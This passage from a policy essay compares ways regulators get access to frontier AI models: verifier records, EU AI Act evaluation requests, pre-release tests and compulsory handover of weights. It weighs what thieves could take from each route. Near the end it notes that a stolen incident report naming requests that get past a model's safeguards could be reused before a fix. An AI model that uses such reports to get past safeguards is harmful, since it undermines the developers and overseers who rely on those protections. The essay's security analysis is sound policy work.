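Verifiers would also have to keep their unredacted reports and supporting materials for at least five years and give the Commerce Department and the Attorney General access on request. Sensitive material might therefore also be stored outside the developer, even if no outsider could log in to the developer's systems. California's SB 53 exposes less because a developer that redacts a published document keeps the unredacted information itself for five years, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require the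 developer to send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy.

### Access for evaluation and testing

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It may do this to judge compliance when the provider's documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission can request access through a programming interface "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, and set a deadline for providing access. A provider that refuses risks the same fine as one that ignores a request to withdraw its model.

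The Commission has a strong legal power to request access, but it has no route of its own into the model, because the provider has to create the account or deliver the code after a specific request. Source code is more sensitive than an ordinary account because it can reveal how a company trains its models and where its software is weak. The clause does not mention weights, though "further appropriate technical means" might be broad enough to include them. If the evaluation took place on the provider's premises, the Commission would usually not need to take a copy.

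Government institutes also test models before release, mostly by agreement. In November 2024, the British and American AI safety institutes published the results of their joint pre-release test of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Mollenkamp reported in CQ Roll Call in June 2026 that President Trump had just signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. For such a test, a developer can give the institute an account for a few weeks, keep the weights on its own servers, and then close the account. Refusing a voluntary review may still be hard, since the government can also restrict a company's exports, but that pressure does not give officials a technical route into its systems.

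A stolen test account would be more useful to a thief than a stolen report, because the thief could use the unreleased model. Testers sometimes need a version with its safeguards turned off to find out what the model can do, and a thief would value that version most. But the thief could only send requests to the model, not change it or cut off its users, and the developer could cancel the account as soon as it noticed the misuse.

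### Handing over the weights

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would go further. It would set up a compulsory testing programme at the US Department of Energy. Developers would have to provide whatever the programme needed on request, which could include a model's code, training data and weights. Those that refused could not release their models and would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

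Officials would have to ask for the weights, but only once. After that, the department could run and examine its copy whenever it liked, without the developer's help or knowledge. If the developer had kept the model private, this would be exceptional access in the original sense, as it would be if a regulator kept the training snapshots described in the section on metering. The FRONTIER Act would bar new state rules requiring developers to provide weights or source code for safety audits, but Congress could still impose such a requirement.

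Supporters of such a programme reasonably argue that testers with the weights can examine a model's internal workings and retrain it to see whether its safeguards survive, which an ordinary account doesn't allow. These testers also don't have to trust that the company has given them the same model it uses itself. Both arguments support letting testers work with the weights, which they can do on the developer's machines under joint supervision. A copy in a government laboratory is necessary only if the government can't trust the developer to run those machines honestly.

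| Kind of access | How the outsider gets it | What a thief could take from the outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report | The company writes it after each incident | Descriptions of failures and weaknesses |
| Annual audit | The company admits the auditor and can forbid copying | The auditor's report and any notes the company allowed |
| Licensed verifier | The company responds to repeated requests | Years of supporting material, and a login if the verifier has one |
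| EU evaluation | The company responds to a specific legal request | A temporary account, and perhaps source code |
| Pre-release test | The company opens an account for the test | Use of an unreleased model until the company closes the account |
| Weights held by an authority | The company hands them over once | A working copy of the model that nobody can recall |

### What thieves could learn and what they could do

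Each report an authority collects is another copy that someone could steal, and a collection of reports would show an attacker where many companies are weak. In January 2024 an intruder broke into an online tool that CISA, the U.S. cybersecurity agency, had used to collect chemical plants' security plans and vulnerability assessments. CISA found no evidence that the intruder had copied anything, but warned the plants that someone might have seen their submissions. The FRONTIER Act would create more copies than a single federal store, because attorneys general in all 50 states could opt in to receive incident reports. Its limit on access to staff who need to know would then depend on the security of up to 50 more offices.

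This objection is sound, but the danger differs from the one that key escrow created. An escrowed key works immediately for whoever holds it. Someone who steals a chemical plant's security plan still needs another way in to open a valve, and someone who steals an incident report still needs one to stop a model or read its users' messages.

Stolen incident reports can still make it much easier to find another way into a model. If a developer reports that a certain kind of request gets past its model's safeguards, anyone who reads the report before the developer fixes the problem can make the same kind of request. Short deadlines increase this risk, because a problem that a developer could fix in 15 days may still be unfixed after 72 hours. Authorities can reduce the risk by asking at first only for the type of incident and its severity, and leaving the technical details with the developer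 until the fix is ready. California's "short and plain statement" allows this, and so do the EU code's staged reports, provided officials don't routinely demand everything at the start.

Model weights are hard to classify as either information or power. Someone who steals them takes information, but also gains complete control of the stolen copy. The thief gains no control over the developer's own servers, so customers would notice no change. The damage would also last longer than the damage from most credential thefts, because a company can cancel a stolen login but not a stolen model.
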